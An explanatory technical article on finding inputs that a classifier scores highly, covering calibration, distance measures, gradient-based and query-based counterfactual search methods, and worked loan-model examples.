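# Finding inputs that a classifier scores highly: counterfactual explanations, adversarial search and what their results show

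## What is the search for, and what does a classifier's confidence measure?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to a class. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's income and debts to predict whether the applicant will repay or default, and an image classifier uses the brightness of each pixel to predict what a picture shows. Most classifiers also produce a score for each class, a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as the model's confidence. Ordinarily, a person supplies an input and gets a score. With some search methods, the user instead chooses a score and the method looks for an input that reaches it. The documentation of DiCE, an open-source library for such searches, describes this as the reverse of the usual what-if question, which anyone can answer by running the model on the changed input.

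People search for high-scoring inputs for different reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for rejected applicants: to understand why they were rejected, to find grounds for contesting the decision, and to learn what to change before they apply again. Developers look for inputs that score well but shouldn't, because these expose faults. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost), which studies classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, adds two more groups: managers, who must judge the risk of deploying a model, and the staff who must tell a customer why the model flagged a page. Auditors check whether changing a person's race or sex would change the decision. Designers of products or molecules usually have no rejected case to repair. They train a model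 on past successes and failures and then search for a new candidate with a high score, so a misleading score leads to a failed experiment.

### From features to a decision

A feature is one recorded property of a case, and an input x is a list of feature values. Take an invented loan model with three features: income, debt and years in the current job. Each is in standard deviations from the mean of past applicants, so 0 stands for an average value and 1 for a value one standard deviation above average. The model weights the features and adds them up:

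logit = 2·income − 1·debt + 2·years − 1

The logit can be any number, positive or negative. An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, and a logarithm undoes the step:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an applicant's income is half a standard deviation below average, their debt is one standard deviation above average, and their years in the job are average. The input is (−0.5, 1, 0). The logit is −1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −3, and the score for "will repay" is 1 / (1 + e³), about 0.047. An applicant who is average on all three features has a logit of −1 and a score of 0.27.

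The same increase in the logit raises the score by different amounts depending on the starting point. Adding 2 to the logit raises the score from 0.05 to 0.27 for our applicant, from 0.50 to 0.88 for someone who starts at a logit of 0, and only from 0.982 to 0.998 for someone who starts at 4. Near the top of the scale, almost identical scores can have very different logits.

A neural network computes a logit by passing the features through many layers of arithmetic. With more than two classes, it computes one logit per class and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the scores add up to 1. A random forest averages the scores of many decision trees without computing a logit. Each tree assigns the input to one of its end points, or leaves, and returns the share of training cases in that leaf that belonged to the class.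 The forest's score therefore changes in jumps as the input changes, and it can equal exactly 0 or 1, where the corresponding logit is infinite.

To turn the score into a decision, the lender also needs a threshold t, and approves when the score is at least t. Many tools set t at 0.5 by default, but the right value depends on what mistakes cost. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard rule from decision theory, which is to choose the action with the higher expected utility. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit, a default loses 4, and a refusal earns nothing. If p is the probability of repayment, approval earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. So this lender should use t = 0.8, a logit of about 1.39, provided that the score is the probability of repayment.

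### Calibration is a property of averages

Whether scores behave like probabilities is the question of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a score of p, a share p turn out to belong to the class:

P(class is correct | score = p) = p, for every p that occurs

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example of calibration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. To test this, analysts sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. In the first, 60 predictions have an average score of 0.9 and 48 are right, so the gap is 0.1. In the second, 40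 predictions have an average score of 0.6 and 24 are right, so the gap is 0. The expected calibration error is then 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than a small older one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. That result no longer holds for neural networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so calibration has to be checked for each model.

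Even a perfect result on such a test does not establish how likely the class is in any single case. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes a decision tree with two leaves that both give a score of 1/4. Calibration requires only that the class occurs in a quarter of the cases in the two leaves taken together. If the leaves are equally large, the true rates could be 10 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other, and the tree would still pass. The paper's extreme example is a football forecaster who gives the home team a 60 per cent chance in every match. If home teams do win 60 per cent of the time, the forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which matches the home team is more likely to win.

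Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss, and measure it as a variance. For the two leaves it is 0.15², or 0.0225. The standard repairs for miscalibration don't change it, because they only relabel scores, and cases that shared a score before the repair still share one afterwards. Platt scaling, for example, replaces the logit z by az + b, with a and b fitted on held-out data, before applying the sigmoid. If a repair also preserves the order of the scores, searching for a repaired score of 0.8 is the same as searching for some other raw score, and the same inputs qualify.

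Calibrating for each individual is difficult in practice because nobody observes an individual's probability of repaying, only whether that person repaid. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces a further, conceptual difficulty to the reference class problem. An applicant belongs to many groups at once, by age, region, occupation and so on. Repayment rates differ between these groups, and calibration within any one group does not determine which rate is the applicant's own.

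Calibration is defined as an average over cases that arise in the data, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence is accurate for inputs produced by a search. The search selects inputs by their score, and they may combine features in ways that no applicant ever has.

### Four different questions

"Find an input that the classifier scores highly" can mean at least four things, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

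- What is the nearest input to a given starting case that reaches the threshold? This is the rejected applicant's question, and the answer is a counterfactual. When the score varies smoothly, the answer sits right at the threshold, since any input with score to spare could move a little closer to the starting case. An applicant who follows such advice to the letter would only just get the loan.

- Which input has the highest score of all? Here there is no starting case and no distance. The answer depends heavily on which inputs are eligible. In the loan model the score keeps rising with income and never reaches a maximum, so the question has no answer until somebody sets limits on the features.

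- Which are all the inputs that reach the threshold? Mathematicians call this set the preimage. For the loan model with t = 0.5 it is easy to describe, as everything on one side of the plane 2·income − debt + 2·years = 1. For a neural network, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats exact computation as intractable and settles for bounds: an inner region in which every input qualifies, though it misses some, or an outer region that contains every qualifying input along with some that fail. *PREMAP* (2024) sets this apart from the more common verification problem, in which the user already has a region in mind and wants a yes or no on whether all of it qualifies.

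- Which small change makes the model err? The answer is an adversarial example. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who obtains a loan by declaring two more pets than she owns. To count as an error the new classification must be wrong, so this question needs a fact that the score can't supply, namely the true class of the changed input.

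The question about the nearest input and the question about errors share a mathematical form, and most of the methods in the field are ways of solving it. Write x for the starting case, x' for the candidate, d for a distance and A for the set of allowed inputs:

minimise d(x, x') subject to score(x') ≥ t and x' in A

The set A is optional. In image work it often only keeps each pixel between black and white. With DiCE, a user can choose which features may vary and set a range for each. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing these methods, fixes sex and age when it runs them on census data about income. Removing a constraint never increases the minimum distance, so an unexpectedly close solution is sometimes a sign that someone left out a constraint.

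### What "near" means

The remaining choice is d, and it matters more than it looks. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes of a long list of distance-based methods that they all share one definition and differ in the distance they plug into it. Four distances cover most of the practice:

- L0 is the number of features that differ between x and x'. The size of each change is irrelevant.
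- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |x'ₖ − xₖ| over the features k.
- L2 is the straight-line length, √(Σ (x'ₖ − xₖ)²).
- L1 divided by the median absolute deviation is Σ |x'ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ, where MADₖ measures how widely feature k varies in the data.

Suppose two candidates both reach the threshold. One changes a single feature by 2, and the other changes three features by 1 each. The single change is nearer under L0 (1 against 3) and L1 (2 against 3), but farther under L2 (2 against √3, about 1.73). Because L2 squares each change, one large change adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total, so minimizing L2 tends to spread the change over many features. L1 counts every unit of change equally, so minimizing it tends to concentrate the change in the few features that raise the score most per unit. L0 counts the changed features, so minimizing it is the most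 direct way to get a short list of changes. RecourseBench reports both L0 and L2, on the grounds that people find it easier to understand and carry out a plan with fewer changes.

Dividing a change in a feature by the feature's median absolute deviation makes changes in different units comparable. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median. For five incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 100 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 70, and the median absolute deviation is 10. A raise of 15 thousand then counts as 1.5. If the richest person earned a million, the median absolute deviation would still be 10, while the standard deviation would rise from about 29 to about 389. If more than half the people share the same value, as in a yes-or-no feature where most answers are no, the median absolute deviation is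 zero. The formula then divides by zero, so the user has to pick another scale.

Wachter and colleagues show how much hangs on this. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (roughly 0 to 4) and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to differ for the prediction to equal the average. For two white students, with race restricted to its two real values, the search returned these pairs of grade-point average and exam score:

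| Distance | Student with 3.7 and 48.0 | Student with 2.7 and 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, raw units | −1.6 and 45.9 | 8.4 and 20.6 |
| Squared L2, each term divided by the feature's standard deviation | 3.5 and 33.1 | 2.9 and 34.1 |
| L1 divided by the median absolute deviation | 3.7 and 32.4 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

In raw units, a change of one grade point counts as much as a change of one exam point, although a single grade point covers about a quarter of its scale, and the search returns grade-point averages that no student can have. Rescaling keeps the averages within the possible range. L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation also leaves the grade-point average unchanged, so the explanation needs only one sentence about the exam. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still uses this distance to measure closeness.

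The loan model avoids the problem of units because its features are already in standard deviations. But one standard deviation of debt still counts the same as one of years in the job, even though an applicant may find debt far easier to change. None of the four formulas accounts for this difference unless someone adds a weight for it.

### Where the idea came from

The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophy. Building on work by Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kit Fine's 1975 objection that there would have been a war had Nixon pressed the nuclear button, yet a world in which he presses it and the wiring fails is much more like ours than a world at war. The computational work developed separately.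 In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a working paper from March 2011, Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal from a document changes its class. One of their examples lists six words, including "welcome", without which a page would no longer be classified as adult content. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that gives it a chosen wrong label, found changes too small for people to notice, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Wachter and colleagues combined these ideas in 2017. They took the closest world from Lewis, borrowed optimisation techniques from the adversarial literature, and proposed the result as an explanation for people affected by automated decisions. For example, an applicant would be told "You were denied a loan because your annual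 income was £30,000" and that £45,000 would have been enough. They also called adversarial perturbations "a counterfactual by a different name", which Freiesleben and others dispute. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that the closest point that flips the prediction remains a popular choice in research on recourse, meaning the actions by which a person can turn a refusal into an approval, but that closeness alone doesn't make a recommendation reasonable.

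## How is such an input found when the model's gradient is available?

The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For a neural network, anyone who has the model, such as the lender who built it, can compute the gradient exactly, but an applicant who sees only decisions can't. A search can use the gradient to move all the features at once in a direction that raises the score, instead of trying changes one by one.

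### The linear case

In the loan model the logit is a weighted sum, so its slopes are the same everywhere. They are simply the weights, w = (2, −1, 2), and the nearest solution follows from a formula. Our applicant has a logit of −3. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so the logit has to rise by 3. A change δ raises it by w·δ, which is twice the change in income, minus the change in debt, plus twice the change in years. Among all changes of a given length, this sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as w, and it then equals the length of δ times the length of w. The length of w, written ‖w‖, is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A rise of 3 therefore needs a change of length at least 1, and the change that achieves this is

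δ = (logit(t) − logit(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

where logit(x) is the model's logit for the starting case. For the applicant, δ is 3 · (2, −1, 2) / 9, or about (0.67, −0.33, 0.67): income and years in the job go up by two thirds of a standard deviation, and debt goes down by one third. Higher thresholds need longer changes in the same direction. The length is 1.46 for t = 0.8, 1.73 for t = 0.9 and 2.53 for t = 0.99.

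All this assumes L2 distance. Under L1, only the gain per unit of change matters. One unit more of income or years adds 2 to the logit, while one unit less of debt adds only 1. The smallest change is therefore to raise income by 1.5, raise years by 1.5, or split the 1.5 between them, leaving debt as it is. (The L2 solution is longer under L1, at 1.67.) Two programs could therefore return different recommendations for the same applicant, one to earn more and the other to stay longer in the job, and both would be correct. An exact tie needs equal weights, but when two weights are nearly equal, slightly rescaling the features is enough to switch the recommendation.

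### Wachter and colleagues' algorithm

A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so the formula is only a local approximation. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking classifiers, handles this by applying the formula repeatedly and recomputing the gradient after each step. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that on linear models, DeepFool's answers can be the same as those of a counterfactual search.

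The search they compare it with is the one that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It turns the constraint into a penalty and minimises

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's output for the candidate x', y' is the output the user wants, and λ sets how much a miss costs compared with distance. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and pick a random candidate x'.
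2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to x', move x' a small step downhill, and repeat until the expression stops falling.
3. If the output is still too far from y', raise λ and continue.
4. Repeat from other random candidates and keep the best result.

Training a network uses much the same computation, but adjusts the weights while the inputs stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seems to work equally well for finding such an input. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts each variable's step size based on its recent gradients.

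The loan model shows why λ has to rise. Take squared L2 distance, use the logit as the output, set the target to 0 and give both terms equal weight (λ = 1). For a linear model, the solution that Pawelczyk and colleagues derive simplifies to

δ = (y' − logit(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ)

They attach λ to the distance instead, so their λ is the inverse of this one. With λ = 1, the applicant's change is 3 · w / 10, or (0.6, −0.3, 0.6). The logit rises by 2.7 to −0.3, and the search stops at a score of 0.43. This is the true minimum of the expression, because moving closer to the threshold would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the penalty, but the applicant would still be refused. The score is 0.492 with λ = 10 and 0.499 with λ = 100. No finite λ brings it to 0.5, so in practice one aims slightly past the threshold or accepts a small gap, and then checks the result against the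 model.

The result also depends on which model output is used as f. If f is the score and the target is 0.5, the squared miss cannot exceed 0.25, however far away the applicant is. With λ = 1, the search then barely moves and stops at a score of 0.058.

The documentation of mlxtend's *create_counterfactual*, an open-source implementation of the same objective, includes a similar example in which the user starts with a flower of one iris species and asks for a probability of 1 that it belongs to another. With λ = 1, the search increases the petal length from 1.5 to 6.45 centimetres and reaches a probability of 0.687. A second example, which uses only petal measurements, raises λ in steps of 0.1 until the probability is within 0.3 of the target. It stops at λ = 1.1 with a probability of about 0.70. This tolerance is very loose, and a user with a threshold of 0.8 would have to tighten it.

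### What the search returned on real data

Wachter and colleagues ran the algorithm on the law-school network from the discussion of distances. The network has two hidden layers of 20 units each. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the first search treated race as an ordinary number. With L2 distance in raw units, it returned a race value of 0.3 for one white student and values of −0.3 and −0.4 for two black students.

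To get rid of these meaningless values, they ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This fixed the race values but made the problem with units more visible. For the white student with a grade-point average of 3.7, the first search had relied mainly on changing race to 0.9. With race fixed, the grade-point average had to change instead, which explains the impossible −1.6 in the earlier table.

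Under L1 distance weighted by the median absolute deviation, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score for the white students. For the two black students, they also changed race. One of them, with an exam score of 28.0, would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the recorded race "white". So the network's predictions for these students depend on race.

Their other test used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a risk score for diabetes between 0 and 1. They asked what would have to differ for the score to be 0.5. This time they used the weighted L1 distance from the start and kept every feature within the range seen in the training data. For two of the three women they describe, only the insulin level two hours after a glucose test changed, to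 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For the third, both plasma glucose and insulin had to change. All three results have a score of 0.51, slightly above the target. The difference hardly matters for an explanation, but if a clinic treated every woman at 0.5 or above as high-risk, all three women would still be high-risk after the changes.

### Keeping the search within limits

Capping a feature is the simplest form of projection, which moves the candidate to the nearest allowed point after each gradient step. When each feature has its own range, the program sets any value outside its range to the nearer limit.

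Suppose the applicant can't change their income and can add at most 1 to their years in the job. Each step moves the candidate by 0.4 times the logit's gradient, which is (0.8, −0.4, 0.8), and projection then undoes whatever isn't allowed. To keep the arithmetic short, the steps leave out the distance term:

| Step | Change in income | Change in debt | Change in years | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
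| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The third step goes a little too far. The nearest allowed solution reduces debt by exactly 1, and its L2 length is 1.41, compared with 1 when income was free to change. Projecting during the search matters because if the lender had computed the unrestricted solution and then restored income to its old value, the applicant's score would have been 0.21.

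*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) describes a program that takes a gradient step, reapplies the user's constraints and repeats. A user can fix a feature, give it a range or let it move in only one direction, so that age, for example, can rise but not fall. A range alone doesn't rule out impossible changes. As the DiCE documentation points out, 20 is a possible age, but a 22-year-old can't become 20.

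Without such limits, the results can be absurd. In the same documentation, a gradient search looks for changes that would move a 50-year-old man from the high-income class to the low-income class. One result makes him 23 and cuts his working week to 13 hours, and another makes him 17 and changes his race. When Sanderson and colleagues searched for ways to move an overweight person to normal weight, all five solutions made the person shorter, by 3 to 10 centimetres.

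### Features that are categories

Gradient methods rely on changing features by small amounts, which isn't possible for a category. Programs usually encode a category as a set of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest, and a gradient step turns these numbers into fractions.

Running the search separately for each value, as in the law-school experiment, avoids the problem, but the number of runs multiplies with each feature, so three features with five possible values each need 125 runs. The DiCE method, from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), lets every column vary between 0 and 1 during the search and adds a heavy penalty if a feature's columns don't sum to 1. When the search ends, it picks the category with the largest value.

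That final rounding can push the score back below the threshold. Suppose owning a home adds 2 to an applicant's logit and renting adds nothing, and the search ends exactly at the threshold of 0.5, with 0.4 for owning and 0.6 for renting. The columns sum to 1, so there is no penalty, and together they add 0.8 to the logit. Rounding makes the applicant a renter, which removes that 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.31. The program therefore has to run the rounded input through the model again to check its score.

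*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a different method, the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to a number for each category and then applies a softmax with adjustable sharpness. A sharp softmax puts nearly all the weight on one category but still has a gradient, so the classifier's gradient can guide the choice of category too.

### Several solutions at once

One nearest solution may be useless to the person who receives it, for example if it asks for a new job and they can't move. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering the different results of their random restarts as alternatives, but nothing in that procedure keeps the restarts from ending in the same place. Mothilal and colleagues put variety into the objective itself. They search for k solutions c₁ to cₖ together and minimise

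average loss(cᵢ) + λ₁ · average distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The loss penalizes missing the desired class. K is a k × k matrix whose entry for solutions i and j is 1 / (1 + distance(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Its determinant, det(K), grows as the solutions spread out.

With two solutions, the diagonal entries are 1, because each solution is at distance 0 from itself. If the other two entries are a, the determinant is 1 − a². Two identical solutions have a = 1 and a determinant of 0. The two tied answers for the loan applicant were to raise income by 1.5 or years by 1.5. For numerical features the method averages the scaled changes, so, ignoring the scaling, the distance between the two answers is (1.5 + 0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1. That makes a = 0.5 and the determinant 0.75. Both answers are equally far from the applicant, so offering one of each scores better under the objective than offering either one twice. The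 determinant can't exceed 1, which limits what the search can gain by pushing solutions further apart. Mothilal and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 after trying a grid of values.

Their choice of loss deals with overshoot. If the loss measures the gap between the score and 1, the search has a reason to keep going long after the decision has changed, and we saw that a score of 0.99 costs the loan applicant two and a half times as much change as a score of 0.5. With a loss of this kind, Mothilal and colleagues found features such as income running to the ends of their ranges. They use a hinge loss instead:

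loss = max(0, 1 − logit)

It falls steadily as the logit rises, reaches zero at a logit of 1 (a score of 0.73), and stays there. Above that, only the distance and diversity terms affect the result.

The margin above 0.5 also makes it possible to reduce the number of changed features. That number moves in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the method reduces it after the search. It resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision holds. The shortest change that takes the loan applicant to a logit of 1 is (0.89, −0.44, 0.89). Cancelling the change in debt lowers the logit to 0.56, still above the threshold, so the applicant does not need to change the debt.

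Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering income, credit risk, peer-to-peer loans and bail, with a small neural network for each and 500 test cases. They asked for up to 10 solutions per case and counted only distinct ones. Nearly 100 per cent of the solutions were valid. Independent random restarts did as well on the loan data, but on the bail data, which have only one numerical feature, most of the 10 solutions from the restarts were duplicates or invalid. For numerical features, the average difference between solutions was up to eleven times as large as with the other gradient methods, with the largest gap on the loan data with 10 solutions. More variety is expected, since the method rewards it. The solutions were also farther from the starting case, so the user has to weigh a wider choice against larger changes.

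Sanderson and colleagues later compared three gradient methods on 690 credit applications with 14 features. Their own adds terms for the number of changed features and for closeness to real data:

| Method | Average scaled change per feature | Share of features changed | Diversity (higher is more varied) | Average score for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.03 | 10% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
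| DiCE | 0.12 | 28% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 0.15 | 18% | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Wachter and colleagues' method makes by far the smallest changes and ends close to the threshold, as a search for the nearest solution should. Sanderson and colleagues rank their own method first on an average of five measures, but they tuned its settings on the test data, which favours it. I put more weight on the pattern in the table than on the ranking, because the methods that return more varied solutions with higher scores also make larger changes.

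### Where the search gets stuck

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current candidate, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything around it but not the best overall. If the score is 0.2 at the starting case, it might rise to 0.45 one unit away, fall to 0.3 and then climb to 0.7 three units away. With a threshold of 0.5, a search from the starting case climbs to 0.45 and stays there, since every small step from that point lowers the score. Raising λ doesn't help, because it only holds the candidate more firmly at the wrong peak.

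Random restarts are the usual remedy. Sanderson and colleagues add another: when a run ends with a poor result, their program adds random noise to the features it has already changed and resumes the search. This raised the average of their five measures from 0.73 to 0.81 on the credit data and also helped on their two medical datasets, so the plain search had often stopped at a worse result than it could have found. Neither remedy is guaranteed to work. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that gradient methods are extremely popular, but that existing methods usually can't guarantee that a solution is the best one. Even when every run fails, a solution may still exist.

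Flat regions cause a different problem because they give the search almost no slope to follow. In the loan model, the slope of the score is score · (1 − score) times the weights, which is a quarter of the weights at a score of 0.5. The iris flower in the mlxtend example starts with a probability of about 0.00000001 for the desired species, and at a score that low the loan model's slope would be nearly 20 million times smaller than at 0.5. Searching on the logit instead of the score solves this for the loan model, because its logit has the same slope everywhere. A neural network's logit can also have flat stretches, and then it helps to start the search from a different point. mlxtend starts from a randomly chosen case in the data.

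Gradient search can also be slow. In DiCE's documentation, finding four solutions for one person took 93 seconds with a network in TensorFlow and 7 to 9 seconds with one in PyTorch (both are neural network libraries). Random sampling on a random forest found two solutions for another person in about half a second. These times are only roughly comparable because the models and the number of solutions differ, but gradient methods can be slower according to the documentation.

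Many models for tabular data have no useful gradient. A random forest's score is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *DISCOVER* (2026) adds that real systems often sort numbers into bands or apply fixed rules before the data reach the model. If a lender's software replaces an income of £31,400 with the band "£30,000 to £40,000", a raise has no effect on the score unless it moves the income into another band. The system then has no usable gradient for income, even if the model inside it is a neural network.

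## How is it found when the model only answers queries?

A rejected applicant can at best query the lender's model, which means submitting inputs and reading the results. Some systems return a score and others only a decision. The lender's own analysts can also search by query when their model has no useful gradient.

Trying every input becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Ten features with ten values each have 10¹⁰ combinations, which take just under three hours to test at a million queries a second. Twenty such features have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years at the same rate. A practical method therefore has to choose which inputs to query.

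### Sampling outwards from the starting case

One plan is to look close to the starting case and go further out only when nothing turns up. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, call their version growing spheres. It needs no training data and no scores, only decisions:

1. Draw random points within a small radius of the starting case. If any of them gets the desired decision, halve the radius and draw again, until none does.
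2. Draw points from the shell just outside that radius, then from the next shell, and stop at the first shell that contains a solution.
3. Keep the solution closest to the starting case.
4. Undo its smallest changes one at a time for as long as the decision holds, much as DiCE does.

For the loan applicant with a logit of −3, the nearest solution at a threshold of 0.5 lies at an L2 distance of 1. If the search uses shells 0.1 wide with 50 points in each, the first ten shells contain no solution. About 2 per cent of points in the next shell qualify, so the search will probably find one there or slightly further out, after about 550 queries. If that point raises income by 0.8, lowers debt by 0.05 and raises years in the job by 0.75, its logit might be 0.15. Resetting debt to its original value lowers the logit to 0.1, which still means approval. Resetting years in the job as well would lead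 to refusal, so the final recommendation changes both income and years in the job.

Random directions become much less useful as features are added. In the loan model, a quarter of all directions lead to an approval at distance 2. In a linear model with 50 features whose nearest solution is still at distance 1, only about one direction in 10,000 does. Unless the search then samples far more points per shell, it misses the nearest solutions and returns one much further away.

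Laugel and colleagues used 10,000 points per shell and shells 0.001 wide, so finding a solution at distance 1 takes about ten million queries. That is practical on one's own computer but too expensive through a paid service. They tested the method on a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will be shared more than 1,400 times. For 80 per cent of nearly 12,000 test articles, the solution changed nine features or fewer, and no solution changed more than 17. One article needed only two changes to be classified as popular: more shares for the least-shared article it referred to, and more popular keywords.

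### Starting from a real case

For someone who has the training data, every real case that received the desired decision is already a solution. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for exploring models, returns the one nearest to the starting case. This takes almost no time, but the two cases usually differ in many features, most of which may not matter.

The NICE algorithm (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) first finds the nearest training case that belongs to the desired class and that the model classifies correctly. It then tries copying each differing value from that case into the starting case, keeps the copy that raises the score most, and repeats until the decision changes.

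Suppose the nearest such case for the loan applicant has an income of 0.4, a debt of 0.5 and 0.8 years in the job, in standard deviations from the mean. Copying the debt raises the applicant's logit from −3 to −2.5, copying the years raises it to −1.4, and copying the income raises it to −1.2, so NICE makes that last change first. Copying the years as well brings the logit to 0.4, a score of 0.60, and the search stops after five queries with the debt unchanged. The result lies at an L2 distance of 1.20, compared with 1 for the nearest solution, because NICE can change a feature only to the neighbour's value, not to one in between.

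NICE always returns an answer if the data contain at least one suitable case. At worst, it copies every value and ends at the real case itself, so the customer receives another customer's record as an explanation. It also needs few queries, at most m(m + 1)/2 when m features differ, which is 105 for 14 features. A second version divides the gain in score by the added distance, and a third favours changes that keep the input similar to the training data.

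### Several goals at once

Both methods return one solution and define in advance what makes a solution good. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) instead try to minimize four separate quantities: the gap between the score and the desired range, the distance from the starting case, the number of changed features, and the distance to the nearest real case. They measure distance with Gower's measure, which divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts a changed category as 1, and averages over the features.

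Without weights there is no single best candidate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four counts and better on at least one, and the search returns the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose three candidates raise only the loan applicant's income, by 1, 1.5 and 2, and are equally close to real data. The raises of 1.5 and 2 both lead to approval, so the raise of 1.5 dominates the raise of 2. The raise of 1 leaves the score at 0.27, but neither of the others dominates it, because it is the smallest change.

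The search imitates evolution. It starts with a population of candidates in which the features that most affect this applicant's score are changed more often. In each generation, it mixes the feature values of pairs of candidates, changes some values at random, and occasionally resets a feature to its original value. It keeps undominated candidates first and, among similarly ranked ones, prefers those that differ most from the rest. In the paper's benchmark, a population of 20 ran for 175 generations, which took about 3,500 queries.

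Dandl and colleagues tried it on a German credit dataset, starting from a 22-year-old woman who had asked for 5,951 marks over 48 months and whose score for good credit was 0.41. The search returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86 per cent also reduced the amount. This agreement suggests that the length of the loan was her main obstacle, which a single solution couldn't have shown. A user has to filter out the other 54 candidates, which scored below 0.5.

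On ten other datasets, the method's candidates dominated every solution from DiCE, the gradient-based method for varied solutions. But DiCE's objective leaves out two of the four measures used in the comparison, the number of changes and the closeness to real data. Measuring closeness to real data also doesn't rule out implausible values. For one woman in the diabetes data, a candidate lowered her plasma glucose from 120 to about 3.

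### Saving queries with a model of the model

Thousands of queries are too many if each one costs money or if the lender limits them. Bayesian optimisation tries to use fewer by fitting a statistical model that takes little compute to the answers so far. For every untested input, this model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, and a rule uses both to choose the next query. The program then adds the classifier's answer to its data, refits the statistical model and chooses again.

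For example, with a threshold of 0.5, one untested input might have a predicted score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another a predicted score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the second is the better query despite its lower predicted score, because it has about a 25 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, while the first has a chance of less than 1 per cent.

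*ACE* (2025) applies this idea to counterfactuals and compares it with growing spheres on an artificial problem with two features. In the one case shown, it needed 14 queries and growing spheres needed 501. Its solution was 15 per cent further away (0.68 against 0.592), though it changed only one of the two features. This is weak evidence of how it would perform on loan data with 20 features, where the model fitted to the query results has much more space to learn. In the standard form, the time needed to fit that model grows with the cube of the number of queries, so the method is more useful when each query is slow or costs money.

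### Asking a language model to edit its own input

When the classifier is a language model, a quicker method is to ask the model for a small edit to the input that would change its answer. The suggested edit may not work, so the user tests it by submitting the edited input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the model.

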